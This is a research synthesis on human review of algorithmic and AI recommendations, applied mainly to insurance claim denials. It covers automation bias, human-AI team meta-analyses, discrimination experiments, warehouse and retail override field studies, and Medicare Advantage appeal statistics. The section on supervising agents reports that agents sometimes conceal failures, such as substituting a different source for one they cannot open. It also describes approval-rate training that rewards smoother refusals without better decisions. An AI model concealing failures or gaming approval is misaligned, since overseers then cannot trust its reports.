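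When people decide on an amount, they often move part of the way toward the advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 400 South Korean employees chose a pension portfolio, then revised it after seeing either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation. The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37 percent of the gap between the recommendations. If adjusters responded the same way to two programs that valued the same car door at $2,000 and $3,000, their final offers would differ by about $370, even though every adjuster had exercised some judgment. An insurer that counts only how often adjusters change the software's figure would miss this influence.

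### Comparing the pair with the better of the two

Whether human review improves on software and whether software helps humans are separate questions, and experiments often produce different answers to them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies.

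Both analyses use Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two groups' average performance by the standard deviation. A g of 0.5 means one group did better by half a standard deviation.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

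The 2024 analysis found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and people with AI advice 69 percent. For every 100 reviews, people introduced four more errors than they corrected. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time and people with AI advice 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the advice.

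An insurer can't always use whichever is more accurate, its software or its staff. Where only a clinician may deny care, the relevant comparison is between clinicians with automated advice and clinicians working alone, and the experiments are encouraging on that point. An auto insurer setting settlement amounts or a freight broker choosing carriers usually has no such restriction. If its software is already more accurate than its staff, these results suggest that giving staff the final say on every file may add errors.

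The experiments behind these averages had widely differing results, and neither analysis can predict the result for a particular claims department. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis included a test of the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for that analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, its findings agree closely with those of the earlier, manual analysis, so the main pattern is unlikely to be an artifact of older AI.

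### Reviewers and discriminatory advice

Lawmakers often expect human review to catch discrimination as well as ordinary mistakes. Before Green wrote his criticism of oversight policies, he ran several experiments on this with Yiling Chen when both were at Harvard.

For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read 25 profiles of real criminal defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to be arrested again or fail to appear in court if released before trial. Some participants also saw an algorithm's estimate. The profiles stated the defendant's race, which the algorithm did not use. Participants earned more money for more accurate predictions.

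Green and Chen measured the algorithm's influence on the predictions about each defendant as

(t − c) / (r − c)

where r is the algorithm's estimate, t the average estimate of people who saw it, and c the average of people who did not. If people without advice put a defendant's risk at 30 percent, the algorithm says 50 percent and people who see that say 40 percent, the influence is 0.5.

When the algorithm suggested a higher risk than participants would otherwise have given, its influence was 25.9 percent stronger for black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4 percent more likely to go above the algorithm's estimate when the defendant was black. Even when shown the algorithm's estimate, participants predicted less accurately than the algorithm did, and the more confident participants tended to do worse.

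In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) had 2,140 people decide on pretrial release or government home improvement loans. They measured how participants estimated risk separately from how they acted on a given level of risk. The algorithm made the estimates more accurate but also changed how much weight participants gave to risk. In the loan task, participants became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3 percent. In the pretrial task, they reacted more strongly to higher risk, and the racial disparity in detention rose by 1.9 percent.

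The same could happen when an insurer shows an adjuster a fraud score. The adjuster may judge the chance of fraud more accurately and still treat honest claimants worse, because the score makes fraud seem more important than prompt payment. To detect this, the insurer would have to compare how adjusters with and without the score treat claims they consider equally suspicious. Measuring the accuracy of their predictions would not reveal it.

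Although these participants were not judges or loan officers, Green and Chen argue that the results may carry over because judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as laypeople. They cite an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Showing the judges a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a wealthier one.

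The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Each professional made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had performed well.

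One group chose without advice. Another got advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" model that used both and favored men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair and generic models equally. Without advice, they had somewhat favored women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model turned it into discrimination against women. The generic model also led participants to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not remove nationality bias. Yet even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Reviewers can therefore overrule a biased system often and still pass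 on much of its bias.

The study's design may have made the generic model more attractive, because it predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91 percent against 85 percent) and the researchers paid for performance, not fairness. But many real reviewers face a similar conflict. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people described their role as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, which an insurer does not provide by telling its clinicians to "use judgment."

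### Reviewing under a heavier workload

A backlog gives staff a reason to accept whatever the software proposes. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) tested this in *Algorithm Reliance* with a simulated customer service job. Participants made recommendations with a good algorithm, a poorer one or none, and customers arrived at different rates. The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiety?* reports roughly 400 participants.

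In *Algorithm Reliance*, participants followed an algorithm's advice more when customers arrived quickly and when the algorithm was better. Those with the good algorithm made better recommendations than those with none, while those with the poorer one did slightly worse. Participants with an algorithm worked faster than those without one only when the algorithm was good and customers arrived quickly. In the other conditions, deciding whether to trust the algorithm seems to have taken up the time it might have saved.

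Relying more on software under pressure is not necessarily a mistake. In an earlier version, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), the effect of workload on reliance grew over time because busier participants had more experience with the algorithm and more feedback about its results. Claims reviewers also work under pressure but usually don't get this feedback, so they could come to rely on a poor system as readily as on a good one.

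In the pathology experiment described earlier, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, although the number of cases may have been too small to detect a change. It did move people's answers closer to the AI's, which made their errors worse when the AI was wrong. An insurer that tracks only the number of mistakes during a busy month could miss this effect, because underpayments can grow larger without becoming more common.

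### Supervising an agent through many steps

Most of these experiments ask a person to judge one piece of advice at a time. An agent that handles a whole claim gives its reviewer much more to check. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that this work weakens the abilities it requires.

They argue that an agent can produce plans, searches and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and that checking only the final output misses some errors. The agent also asks for permission repeatedly, so people get used to approving. Over months, reviewers who rarely do the underlying work lose skill at it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators get the least practice at the work that matters most when the machine fails.

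Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains or evaluates an agent by how often people approve its work, tired reviewers will reward whatever is easiest to approve. A vendor that judged its claims agent by the share of refusals clinicians sign unchanged could end up with an agent that writes smoother refusal letters without making better decisions.

This position paper reports no new experiment. It draws on older research on automation, studies of people using generative AI, and reports from programmers who supervise coding agents. In one study it cites, experienced programmers trusted an agent's plan to describe what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Another found that agents sometimes conceal failures, such as by using a different source when they can't open the original. This is a serious concern for insurance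 claims because an agent that can't read a fax might summarize it anyway.

There is weaker evidence for a lasting decline in reviewers' skill than for the problem of volume. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but writing an essay is a different task from reviewing someone else's. They acknowledge the objection that people may adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorize. That difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. An insurer could measure both problems by having its reviewers decide some files without the agent every few months.

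### Changes to the review process

Asking people to decide before they see the advice is one of the best-supported measures. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that this reduces over-reliance. It may also reduce bias, though not eliminate it. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen compared several ways of presenting an algorithm's predictions about defendants and loan applicants. Almost all made people more accurate, but none got people to adjust their reliance to the algorithm's actual performance, and none removed racial bias. According to *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), racial disparity was smallest when participants made their own prediction first and then updated it.

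Deciding before seeing the automated advice takes longer, because the reviewer has to read the file properly. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. An insurer might reserve the method for expensive or irreversible denials, which is close to what Mello and colleagues recommend for complex requests.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* also tested an algorithm that gives advice only when it is likely to help. Racial disparities in errors were smaller when people received this advice than in the algorithm's predictions. People made fewer false predictions than the algorithm that black defendants would violate their release terms, but they also missed more of the black defendants who did. For white defendants, both error rates stayed about the same as the algorithm's. Whether this is an improvement depends on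 how one weighs the two kinds of error.

Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it explained its answers, but the comparison was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. *Trusting the Tool* offers a plausible way to reconcile such results. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. For example, a clinician can quickly check a refusal that cites the page with the wound measurements, whereas a fluent paragraph about medical necessity may only make the refusal more convincing.

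The Joint Research Centre experiment suggests that explanations can't be relied on to prevent discrimination. Participants were shown how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so those with the generic model could see an applicant gain points for being a man, but they followed that model as much as others followed the fair one.

Another option is to divide the job between the person and the software. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis did this, too few for a firm conclusion. In the 2026 analysis, pairs that divided the work did better relative to both people alone and whichever of the person or software performed better alone. This comparison was also exploratory and calls for the same caution. The approach is easy to try for claims. Software could find the relevant pages and check the deadlines, while the clinician alone judges medical necessity.

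Mitchell and colleagues propose a second reviewer for consequential actions, but did not test this. A second reviewer could increase total errors even without the confusion that Gaube and colleagues found in their hiring case over who is checking. In the better column of the table in the theory section, one review leaves 200 wrongful denials and 190 wrongful approvals. If an equally skilled second person independently reviews every denial that the first upheld, wrongful denials fall to 80, but wrongful approvals rise to about 376, which raises total errors from 390 to about 456. That may be worthwhile if wrongful denials do much more harm than wrongful approvals, but the insurer should expect the increase. The second reviewer will also catch fewer wrongful denials if both reviewers read the same misleading summary.

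They also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient, that was randomly labeled as coming from a person or an AI. An insurer could use this design to learn whether its clinicians correct harsh decisions as readily as lenient ones, but it would have to stop the planted denials before they reached a patient. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to perform well on the measure without reviewing any better.

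### Short tasks and trained staff

Participants in these experiments judged 12 pairs of applicants or 25 defendants, or worked through a few rounds of a simulated job. A claims reviewer may handle thousands of files, which is enough to learn where the software fails but also to get bored. Errors were also common in many of the experiments. The AI in the hotel and bird tasks was wrong 27 percent of the time. If claims software is wrong once in 100 files, a reviewer can go a long time without seeing a mistake and may stop looking for one.

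Other differences probably make the experiments' results too pessimistic. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study saw every type of information that the generic model used and little else. Claims staff can often find facts outside the file, and the radiology experiment suggests that people can contribute most when they have such additional information. Online workers also gained less from AI than other participants did in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

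Participants in these studies had no supervisor tracking their overrides and no professional license to lose. Those pressures might make a clinician read more carefully, or make it seem safer to leave the software's decision alone, so it is hard to say whether trained staff would do better or worse than the participants did.

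## Field studies of staff who overrule algorithms

Staff in warehouses and shops often overrule software, and their employers can measure some of the results, such as how long a worker takes to pack a box or how much money a product left on the shelf earns or loses. Researchers have used company records and randomized experiments inside companies to find out when these overrides help. The people in these studies are doing their own jobs, unlike the online volunteers in many laboratory experiments. But as in most of those experiments, the software recommends one thing at a time, such as a box or an order quantity.

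### Packing boxes at Alibaba

When a customer orders several items from the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, software tells a warehouse worker which box to use, which items to put in it and in what sequence. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages.

The algorithm was designed to fill each box as fully as possible, but it did not account for whether an item could be folded or squeezed. A worker holding a winter coat can see that it will fit in a smaller box than the one prescribed. Sun and colleagues call choosing the smaller box an information deviation, because the worker uses information the algorithm lacks to find a better solution.

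*Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making* (Imdahl, 2023) reports that when workers switched from the prescribed box, they chose a larger one about three quarters of the time, and packing took about 50 percent longer. An order with many items or odd shapes may fit the prescribed box in only one arrangement, which the worker may be unable or unwilling to find. Sun and colleagues call this a complexity deviation. The 50 percent figure probably overstates the delay caused by switching, since awkward orders would take longer to pack anyway.

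Sun and colleagues then changed the instructions instead of trying to make workers obey them. They trained a model to predict when a worker would switch to a larger box. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet explain that when the predicted chance of being overruled was above 50 percent, the new algorithm prescribed a larger box from the start.

To test this, the researchers randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or to Alibaba's original one. Workers switched to a larger box for 29.5 percent of the packages the model had flagged under the original algorithm and 23.8 percent under the new one. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5 percent. Larger boxes may cost more in material, but Miller (2020) reports in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the savings from fewer delays are greater, and that Alibaba could save more than $2.6 million a year.

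The prediction was often wrong. Under the original algorithm, workers did not switch to a larger box for about 70 percent of the flagged packages, so the new algorithm prescribed larger boxes for many orders that would have fitted in smaller ones. The wasted cardboard costs little. If an insurer used the same method and approved every claim where it expected a clinician to reverse a denial, it would pay some invalid claims. It would also reproduce its clinicians' habits, such as giving in more often to hospitals that telephone repeatedly.

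Workers in both groups could still change the box, so the experiment did not test what would happen if they had to follow instructions. It shows that frequent overrides can result from impractical advice. In that case a company may gain more by fixing the advice than by disciplining its staff.

### Keeping car parts in stock

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) compared letting staff use their discretion with requiring them to follow software recommendations at a retailer of replacement car parts. The software flagged products that stores should stop stocking, and merchants, who choose what each store sells, could keep them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that the merchants overrode the software 71 percent of the time.

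The experiment covered about 4,400 products and 2,800 stores. For each product, the retailer followed the software in roughly 15 percent of the stores, chosen at random, and followed the merchants in the rest. Since every product appeared in both groups, differences between products could not explain the result. The researchers also counted the cost of holding unsold stock, which the retailer estimated at 25 percent of what it paid for a product.

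The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent on average. They raised profits for products whose sales were still growing but lowered them for mature and declining products. This pattern also held when the researchers assumed holding costs of 20 or 30 percent.

A likely reason is that the software has little sales history for a new product. A merchant may know that a popular new car is about to need its first replacement brake pads before sales records could show it. For a twenty-year-old car, past sales already reflect most of what the merchant knows. The result fits with Chen and colleagues' theoretical finding that limits set by people usually add nothing once an algorithm has enough data.

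The retailer would therefore lose money by removing the merchants' discretion entirely, even though their overrides did harm on average. It could let them decide about growing products and follow the software for the rest. An insurer's clinicians might likewise contribute most on new treatments with few past claims. But a long record of claims for a common treatment can be a poor guide for a patient with a rare condition. The insurer would have to find out how many similar patients the software has data on, which is harder than checking a product's age.

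### Changing when a supermarket orders

Store managers often change automatic orders for reasons that are not obvious from head office. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, analyzed orders, shipments and sales for 19,417 item-store combinations in five supermarkets. Managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones.

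The automatic system did not account for the work of handling goods inside the store. If cases of shampoo arrive on the same day as most of the week's groceries, staff have to unpack everything at once. Ordering the shampoo earlier spreads out the work, provided the shelf has room. The system also left out the extra sales a store can make by keeping its shelves better stocked. The statistical results suggest that managers improved on the system by allowing for both.

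The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and made similar adjustments to the automatic orders. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers did, while holding a similar amount of stock. One explanation is that people know a good rule but apply it unevenly from day to day, whereas software can apply it every time. The study analyzed records from five stores and was not a randomized test, and spreading work more evenly does not necessarily raise profits.

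*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes similar behavior but attributes it to behavioral biases. In a field experiment, store managers postponed orders that the software recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none. A head office that saw only the changed dates could not tell whether a manager was avoiding a crowded stockroom or putting off a decision. It would need to know why the manager changed the order and what happened to stock and workload afterwards.

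Removing people from ordering can also improve results. Chen and colleagues cite a field experiment by Liu and colleagues (2022) in which an algorithm reduced shortages and inventory compared with human buyers. This kind of result is most plausible for products with steady demand and good records.

### Screening calls about child maltreatment

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied call screeners at a child maltreatment hotline, who decide which reports need investigation. The screeners saw an algorithm's risk score but could overrule its recommendation. According to Chen and colleagues, a technical fault fed incorrect data into the algorithm, so some of the scores were wrong. The screeners were more likely to overrule the recommendation when the score was wrong.

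The screeners' overrides partly followed the quality of the advice, which is encouraging evidence for human review. By contrast, the packers who switched to larger boxes were often avoiding a difficult arrangement, and the car parts merchants overrode most recommendations whether or not they had better information. A screener can compare a score with the caller's account, which doesn't depend on the faulty data.

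Screeners can override wrong scores more often than right ones and still increase errors overall. If 5 percent of scores are wrong, screeners who override 60 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones introduce about three times as many errors as they correct.

Researchers have drawn different lessons from the hotline. Chen and colleagues cite it as evidence that people can compensate for a defective algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess group it with studies in which people used algorithms imperfectly, and note that assisted decisions in those studies were often no better than unassisted ones. Both readings can be right, since screeners may catch a gross fault in the data and still make poor use of scores that are only slightly off.

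### Managers who bypass Amazon's staffing software

Overrides are hard to judge without a controlled comparison, as a dispute at Amazon shows. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), which summarizes a Business Insider investigation, describes software Amazon is testing to decide how many warehouse staff work at each job. Some managers ignored its recommendations or asked engineers to switch off the automation. Internal documents also mention managers who overstaffed an area and altered time records to hide the hours.

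The managers may have had good reasons. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, some complained that the software recommended staffing cuts after a brief drop in package volume, or moved workers away from urgent areas. But managers also have an interest in keeping extra workers. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that they objected particularly when a recommendation seemed to threaten their own area's productivity.

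Amazon staff wrote in planning documents that the company could not truly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations, and that enforcement was the goal for 2026. A spokesperson disputed the central premise of the Business Insider report, saying that the company was running a small pilot, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that some of the quoted material came from an early planning document.

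The planners have a point about measurement, because when a manager rejects a proposed cut from twelve workers to nine, nobody learns whether nine could have done the work. But enforcing the cut everywhere would leave no way to measure how well the managers' alternative performs. The car parts retailer solved this problem by following its software's recommendations in a randomly chosen minority of stores. Amazon could enforce recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and compare delays, injuries and labor hours with those on other shifts. None of the accounts reports such a comparison, so they don't show whether the managers' overrides helped.

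### Why some overrides help

Overrides have the best record when staff have relevant information that the software lacks, such as that a coat folds or that Saturday's delivery is already too large. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, similarly reports that managers improved forecasts by overriding selectively when historical data were limited or conditions were uncertain.

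People can contribute private information without having the final say. Chen and colleagues describe work by Ibrahim and colleagues (2021) on predicting how long surgery will take. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest asking people how much their additional information should change the forecast, then feeding that adjustment into the algorithm, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. A claims reviewer could similarly enter a missing wound measurement and have the software reassess the request. This would use the reviewer's knowledge of the patient without relying on the reviewer to weigh everything else correctly. But it would be a poor substitute for an override when the coverage rule itself is wrong.

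It is also hard to distinguish knowledge from preference when drivers change delivery routes. A driver who leaves the planned route may know that a street is closed, or may want to finish the day near home. Location data record the detour but not the reason. Comparing the two routes' travel times can also mislead, because the planned time is an estimate that may assume the street is open. A company could ask drivers to choose a reason from a short list, check a sample of the answers, and then add confirmed closures and awkward loading docks to the planning software.

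Feedback also affects which overrides people make. A packer finds out right away whether the items fit. A merchant who keeps a car part sees its later sales, but not what the store would have earned by replacing it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a pricing study by Caro and de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in which managers behaved as if they paid more attention to inventory and sales than to revenue. The researchers tried two ways of making revenue more prominent. An insurer might have the same problem if its reviewers' screens showed how many files they closed today but not how many of their denials were later reversed.

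Private information does little good if staff have reasons to act against it. The retail research summarized in *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* found that overrides could make forecasts worse when managers faced pressure from stakeholders or had misaligned incentives. The supermarket managers personally wanted a quieter stockroom, but a busy one was also costly for the company.

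Staff also need time to use what they know, and companies waste much of that time on recommendations that nobody will change. Imdahl describes a method in which a model predicts which automatic orders a planner is likely to improve, and the system processes the others without review. The cutoff balances gains against costs, like the earlier rule for choosing which files to review, but it depends on the chance that a planner will improve an order rather than the chance that the order is wrong.

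The method automated more than 70 percent of orders. Planners changed 5.9 percent of the rest, and 47 percent of those changes were improvements, or about 28 for every 1,000 orders reviewed. Whether the review pays for itself depends on the size of the gains and losses, since a few corrections can prevent expensive shortages.

If planners see only the orders that resemble ones they improved in the past, the company won't learn when they could have improved the others, so it would have to keep sending them a random sample of those too. An insurer that automated its apparently easy claims would need the same precaution, especially if it automated denials.

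### What profit leaves out of a claimant's rights

The retailers and warehouses could judge an override by its effect on their own costs, but that test would give the wrong result for many insurance claims. Suppose a clinician reverses 100 denials worth $2,000 each, and 80 of the reversals are correct. The insurer pays out an extra $200,000, of which it already owed $160,000. An experiment that measured only short-term profit, as the car parts study did, would count the correct reversals as losses.

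Averages are also less informative about claims. A retailer can offset a $100 loss on one brake part with a $150 gain on another, but a patient who goes without an operation gets no benefit from another patient's correct approval. The insurer would have to count wrongful denials separately from wrongful payments and check whether the denials fall mostly on certain groups of patients, because a low overall error rate could hide both problems.

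A claimant's entitlement doesn't depend on whether paying is efficient, either. A driver whose policy covers a damaged door is owed the repair even if the car is hardly worth fixing. The driver can also reasonably expect a truthful explanation and a chance to correct the record. An insurer could calculate the right amount and still treat the driver badly by refusing to explain it.

For a similar reason, packing time is a poor model for review time. A faster review is useful only if the decision is still correct. A claimant benefits from a quick approval, but a reviewer can save even more time by upholding every denial without reading it.

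An insurer could give a random sample of denied patients an extra independent review before the denial takes effect, and count how many decisions change. If the extra reviewers are reliable, the insurer could use that count to estimate how many wrongful denials its ordinary reviewers miss. Every patient would still get the ordinary review. Copying the car parts experiment would be unethical, because the insurer would have to enforce automated denials on randomly chosen patients.

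Companies can also misjudge overrides in freight if they measure only time or money. A truck driver who overrides the planned route to avoid an icy mountain road may arrive forty minutes late, and that override would count as harmful by the measure used in the packing study.

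## What denial and appeal records show

Most public evidence about wrongful denials comes from how often people appeal and how often they win. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that an insurer reverses in whole or in part. It covers only contested denials, and most patients never contest theirs, so it is not an error rate for all denials.

### Two sets of overturn rates

The fullest counts cover Medicare Advantage, the private plans that more than half of Medicare patients now use instead of the traditional program. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) uses data that these insurers must report to CMS. In 2024, the insurers denied 7.7 percent of prior authorization requests (4.1 million) in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, up from 7.5 percent in 2019,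 and the insurers overturned 80.7 percent of the appealed denials.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) uses 2025 figures that large insurers posted on their websites. The insurers overturned 67 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people with low incomes) and 43 percent in the federal Marketplace, where people buy individual policies.

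The Medicare Advantage figures of 80.7 and 67 percent measure different things, so the drop between them does not show a trend. The first comes from counts reported across the whole program, while the second covers only non-urgent requests at six large insurers and leaves out prescription drugs. KFF also had to weight the 2025 percentages by each insurer's membership, because the insurers did not have to report how many appeals they received. For example, if two insurers have equal membership, and one overturns 90 percent of its 90 appeals while the other overturns 40 percent of its 10, their combined rate is 85 percent, but weighting by membership gives 65 percent.

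Comparing denial rates also requires care, because insurers receive different numbers of requests per member. In 2024 UnitedHealth and Humana each issued about 13 denials per 100 members, although UnitedHealth denied 12.8 percent of requests and Humana 5.8 percent. UnitedHealth received only 1.0 request per member, while Humana received 2.2. Centene received 2.9 requests per member and denied 12.3 percent of them, or about 36 denials per 100 members.

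### The denials nobody appealed

In 2024, 11.5 percent of insurers' denials were appealed, and insurers reversed 80.7 percent of those. The reversals made up about 9.3 percent of all denials, or roughly 380,000. Insurers upheld about 91,000 others on appeal. Nobody appealed the remaining 3.6 million (88.5 percent), and the records do not show how many of those were wrong.

How well appeals work as a safeguard depends heavily on the answer. The table covers a range of error rates for denials that were never appealed, assuming that every denial the insurers reversed was wrong and every one they upheld was right.

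| Assumed share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrongful denials left in place | Share of all wrongful denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 181,000 | 68% |
| 10% | 363,000 | 51% |
| 40% | 1.45 million | 21% |
| 80% | 2.90 million | 12% |

The last row is roughly the result of applying the overturn rate to every denial as an error rate. It is probably much too pessimistic, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. But some people with good cases are too ill to appeal or don't know they can, so the true figure could be well above the first row.

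A reversal on appeal also does not necessarily mean that the original denial was wrong. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. If a clinic forgets to attach the X-ray report, the first reviewer may have been right to refuse on the evidence available, although a phone call to the clinic might have avoided the refusal. An insurer may also reverse a denial for reasons unrelated to the merits, and it may uphold a denial that was wrong.

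None of these figures separates denials that involved AI from the others, and a high overturn rate could come from a bad model, a hurried clinician or a missing fax. CMS receives only totals for each insurance contract, without a breakdown by type of treatment. It is piloting more detailed reporting and expects to extend it to all Medicare Advantage plans in 2027. Even a breakdown by treatment would not show how the software affected decisions unless insurers also recorded what the software had recommended before the reviewer decided.

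### Auditors who reopened the files

A random sample of denials avoids the selection problem, because auditors examine cases whether or not the patient complained. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) used such a sample for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). The office sampled 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. The auditors dropped 70 ineligible cases. Coding experts checked the rest against Medicare's rules, and physicians read the medical records where necessity was in dispute. A panel of three physicians had to agree before the auditors counted a refused treatment as medically necessary.

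An estimated 13 percent of the prior authorization denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. An earlier report by the same office found that insurers overturned about 75 percent of the denials people appealed from 2014 to 2016. Appealed denials are evidently a poor guide to the rest, because the auditors should have found far more than 13 percent if unappealed denials had been wrong that often.

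The audit found that insurers reversed only about a quarter of the wrongful denials within three months, or 3 percent of the denials it examined. In the sample, insurers reversed every wrongful prior authorization denial that somebody appealed, but most people who were wrongly denied had not appealed.

Many of the wrongful denials came from the insurers' own criteria. One company refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare had no such limit, and the physicians found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. A reviewer who applied the company's rule correctly would have made the same mistake. In other cases, insurers asked for records that were already in the file and denied the request when the doctor did not send them again.

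The auditors also found that 18 percent of the denied payment requests should have been approved. Most of the wrongful denials in the sample came from human error in manual review or from badly programmed systems. In one case, a reviewer overlooked an authorization on file for a cancer patient's radiation treatment. In another, an insurer wanted staff to check bills from providers with several taxpayer numbers, but its system didn't send them to anyone. The software selected the wrong number and denied a $108 claim, and the insurer said the same fault might have affected 163 other requests.

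These results come from a sample covering one week in 2019, before insurers could use today's AI agents. HHS OIG could not always tell whether CMS would have considered the insurer's stricter criteria improper. Rules that took effect for 2024 coverage clarified that Medicare Advantage plans may not be more restrictive than traditional Medicare, so the error rate may have changed. Auditors could still use the same method to compare denials that software recommended with denials that staff made alone.

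Other audits check procedure instead of medical judgment. HHS OIG's *Health Share of Oregon Did Not Always Comply* (2026) examined 100 of the 27,032 prior authorization denials that Oregon's largest Medicaid plan of its kind issued in 2023. Twenty-one broke at least one federal or state requirement. In 13 of the 100, the decision-maker lacked the required expertise. Nurses, benefit specialists and other staff issued these denials under standing orders written by medical directors or dentists. One nurse denied neck injections although the request included a letter explaining that two other doctors had found them medically necessary.

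Those 13 cases show how a plan can fail to meet a requirement for expert review even without AI. In each case, a person applied a fixed rule, and nobody with the right training considered the patient. Health Share checked a sample of its subcontractors' files every quarter but missed some problems of this kind. The audit does not establish how many of the 21 patients should have received the treatment. One plan's results also don't represent all plans. HHS OIG's *Louisiana Healthcare Connections Generally Complied With Federal and State Process Requirements* (2026) reported better results for a Medicaid insurer in another state.

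### Care after a hospital stay

Overturn rates vary widely between treatments. In June 2026 the inspector general published two reports on requests that patients leaving the hospital had made to 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024. Long-term care hospitals treat people with several serious conditions, rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy after events such as strokes, and skilled nursing facilities offer less intensive care. The rates in the first three columns below come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The last column is the appeal rate multiplied by the overturn rate.

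| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | All denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The overturn rates range from 36 to 95 percent, but the share of all denials that insurers reversed varies little. If more people appeal, a low overturn rate can therefore lead to nearly as many corrections as a high one.

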